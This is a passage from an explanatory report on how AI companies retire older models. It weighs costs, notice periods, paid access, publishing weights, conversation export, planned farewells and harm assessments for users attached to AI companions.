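F is the monthly cost of keeping the model available at all, N is the number of users, and c is the cost of the computing that one user's messages need. Suppose F is $1 million and c is $5, both invented figures.

| People who still use the model | Cost per person per month |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | $15 |
| 20,000 | $55 |
| 1,000 | $1,005 |

The devoted user in the earlier example lost $50 a month when their model disappeared. If everyone who stayed valued it that much, the model would be worth running for at least about 22,000 people, since $1 million divided by $45 is 22,222. A popular chatbot with hundreds of thousands of devoted users at retirement would easily meet that threshold, but a specialised model with a few hundred would not.

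The company could reduce F by running the old model more slowly or making people wait. Mowshowitz thinks access to major models would be worthwhile even if it were expensive and somewhat worse than before. People who want a companion's familiar voice may accept a ten-second delay, though a call centre wouldn't.

F also includes the effect on other users, which is harder to price. Chips that hold an old model can't serve a new one, so when chips are scarce, keeping a model for a small group can mean slower answers or tighter limits for everyone else. Google gave this kind of reason in September 2026, when it limited its 2.5 models to existing users, saying it wanted to keep enough capacity for old and new work.

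### Longer notice

The simplest proposal is to give people more notice. The company would pay for this, mostly by running the old model for longer. If running it costs $1 million a month, raising the notice from 15 days to 90 would cost about $2.5 million.

Limited evidence suggests that advance notice helps. In the small experiment in which an AI companion ended with or without warning, people who were warned felt less loss. Longer notice seems to help some developers far more than others, since many repairs came late even after six months' notice. People can only use the time if they know about it, so emailing everyone who recently used the model would probably help more than giving an extra month after an announcement that few of them read.

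Setting a retirement date at launch, as Microsoft does, takes almost no effort and lets people decide how much to invest in a model before they rely on it. It also makes clear that even a popular model won't be available forever. But companies are often vague about dates because they don't know how soon the next model will be ready, and a fixed date would sometimes make them keep running a model that hardly anyone uses.

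Promises of notice do not cover every case. OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to give less notice for safety reasons. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 in June 2026, the company's 60-day minimum notice did not protect customers. They have the model back, and Anthropic now lists it as active until at least June 2027.

### Paid access to old models

Some campaigners have offered to pay extra for GPT-4o. Businesses can already buy extra time with a retiring model at AWS, where the model's maker sets the price for the final months. Barking Iguana, an engineer's blog, reports that from December 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, double its launch price.

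Charging users for access to a retired model is fair in the sense that the people who benefit cover the cost. But it excludes those who can't afford it, and a person who works extra shifts to keep an AI companion has little protection against the next price rise. It could also tempt a company to retire popular models early and charge more for them. Including the old model in an ordinary subscription, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 3, avoids both problems by spreading the cost over all subscribers, most of whom never use it.

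The stronger objections concern safety. GPT-4o scored worse than newer models at noticing a crisis, and its makers face lawsuits over deaths. A company that kept selling access to such a model after learning of these dangers would take a serious legal and moral risk. It could keep the router that sends distressed users to a safer model, but many people who want GPT-4o back object to the router.

Longer access can also deepen dependence, so someone who keeps a companion for another year may find it harder to give up. Companies can at least prevent new attachments by closing an old model to new users. Google, Microsoft and AWS do this for business reasons, and Replika did it when it restored its old version only for people who had already signed up. Extra time is easiest to justify if existing users have some say in how their access ends.

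### Publishing retired weights

The #keep4o campaign has asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, and a thread on the company's forum contains the same request for Sora 2, its video model. Publishing a model's weights would end the company's control over whether people can use it, as is already the case with existing open-weight models.

If a company released a model's weights, users would have to rent or buy powerful computers, or find someone to host the model for them. The company would reveal trade secrets, which Mowshowitz thinks is too much to ask of Anthropic. The public would bear the harm if somebody misused the model, and the company could never take the weights back.

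Publishing a two-year-old model probably adds a modest risk of misuse, because people can already download capable ones. But a published GPT-4o would come without ChatGPT's safety checks, so anyone could build a companion app on it with no age limits and no way to notice a user in crisis. Even some people who care about models' welfare are wary of publishing them. Janus, a pseudonymous commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared publishing a model's weights to letting everyone copy a person's brain.

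Janus suggested having a trusted third party run the model if the company didn't want to. A university or public archive could do this for researchers without serving companion apps. This would need public or charitable money and would help scientists much more than people who miss a companion.

### Export of a companion's history and character

A company could let users download their conversations, the facts the app has saved about them, and the description of the companion's character. The company would pay for some engineering. Users would do the rest of the work, and those with little time or technical skill would benefit least.

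The comparison of 30 disruptions gives some evidence that export helps, since loneliness rose more where companies offered no practical help. But export does little for people who see the companion and the model as the same thing.

Exporting conversations with an AI companion may prolong some people's grief. Poonsiriwong and colleagues discuss the psychological idea that mourners can keep a healthy bond with the dead through mementos, but warn that with an AI companion this could keep a person stuck. Someone with a full archive can always try again to bring the companion back. That seems a reason to offer help alongside the archive rather than refuse people their own conversations.

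### Planned farewells

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose planning how a person's relationship with an AI will end before it begins. They illustrate four ideas with prototypes and draw on the dual process model of grief, in which people cope by moving back and forth between facing the loss and getting on with their lives.

| Idea | Prototype |
|---|---|
| Give people a clear ending | A companion that looks like a cloud, with a lifespan the user knows from the start |
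| Help them rebuild their lives | A companion that sets goals to practise with other people |
| Keep fantasy separate from life | Role-play that the app clearly marks as fiction |
| Leave them with something lasting | An ending that reviews the social skills the user has learned |

These prototypes rest on grief research and on the posts the researchers studied, in which people who chose the ending themselves seemed to move on more easily. This evidence justifies trying the idea but can't show how well it would work. Someone looking for a partner might also see a cloud with a known lifespan as a toy and choose a rival app that promises a permanent companion.

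The main obstacle is that a company pays to design an ending that helps users return to human friends, then loses their subscriptions if it works. Competing companies are unlikely to design such endings without a rule that applies to all of them.

Smaller measures would cost less. Before a model is retired, an app could tell users the exact last day, let them choose an earlier one, and offer a final conversation that the company doesn't interrupt. The company should not use that conversation to sell them the replacement.

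### Assessing the harm before a change

Companies already test a new model before releasing it. They could also check what people would lose before withdrawing an old one. This would take some staff time and might delay the withdrawal if people stood to lose a lot.

A company planning to change or retire a model could start with the four features that Do and colleagues rated in their comparison of 30 disruptions: whether the change disrupts a relationship, affects a vulnerable group, comes with a clear explanation and brings practical help. The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 would have done badly on most of these. The evidence that the features predict harm comes from only 19 events, so a company could use them as a checklist but not as a precise score.

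The company also has usage records that outsiders lack. It could count how many of the people who chose a model yesterday had also chosen it on at least 25 of the last 30 days, which would show whether a model with a small share has a devoted following. It could then write to those people before announcing a retirement date.
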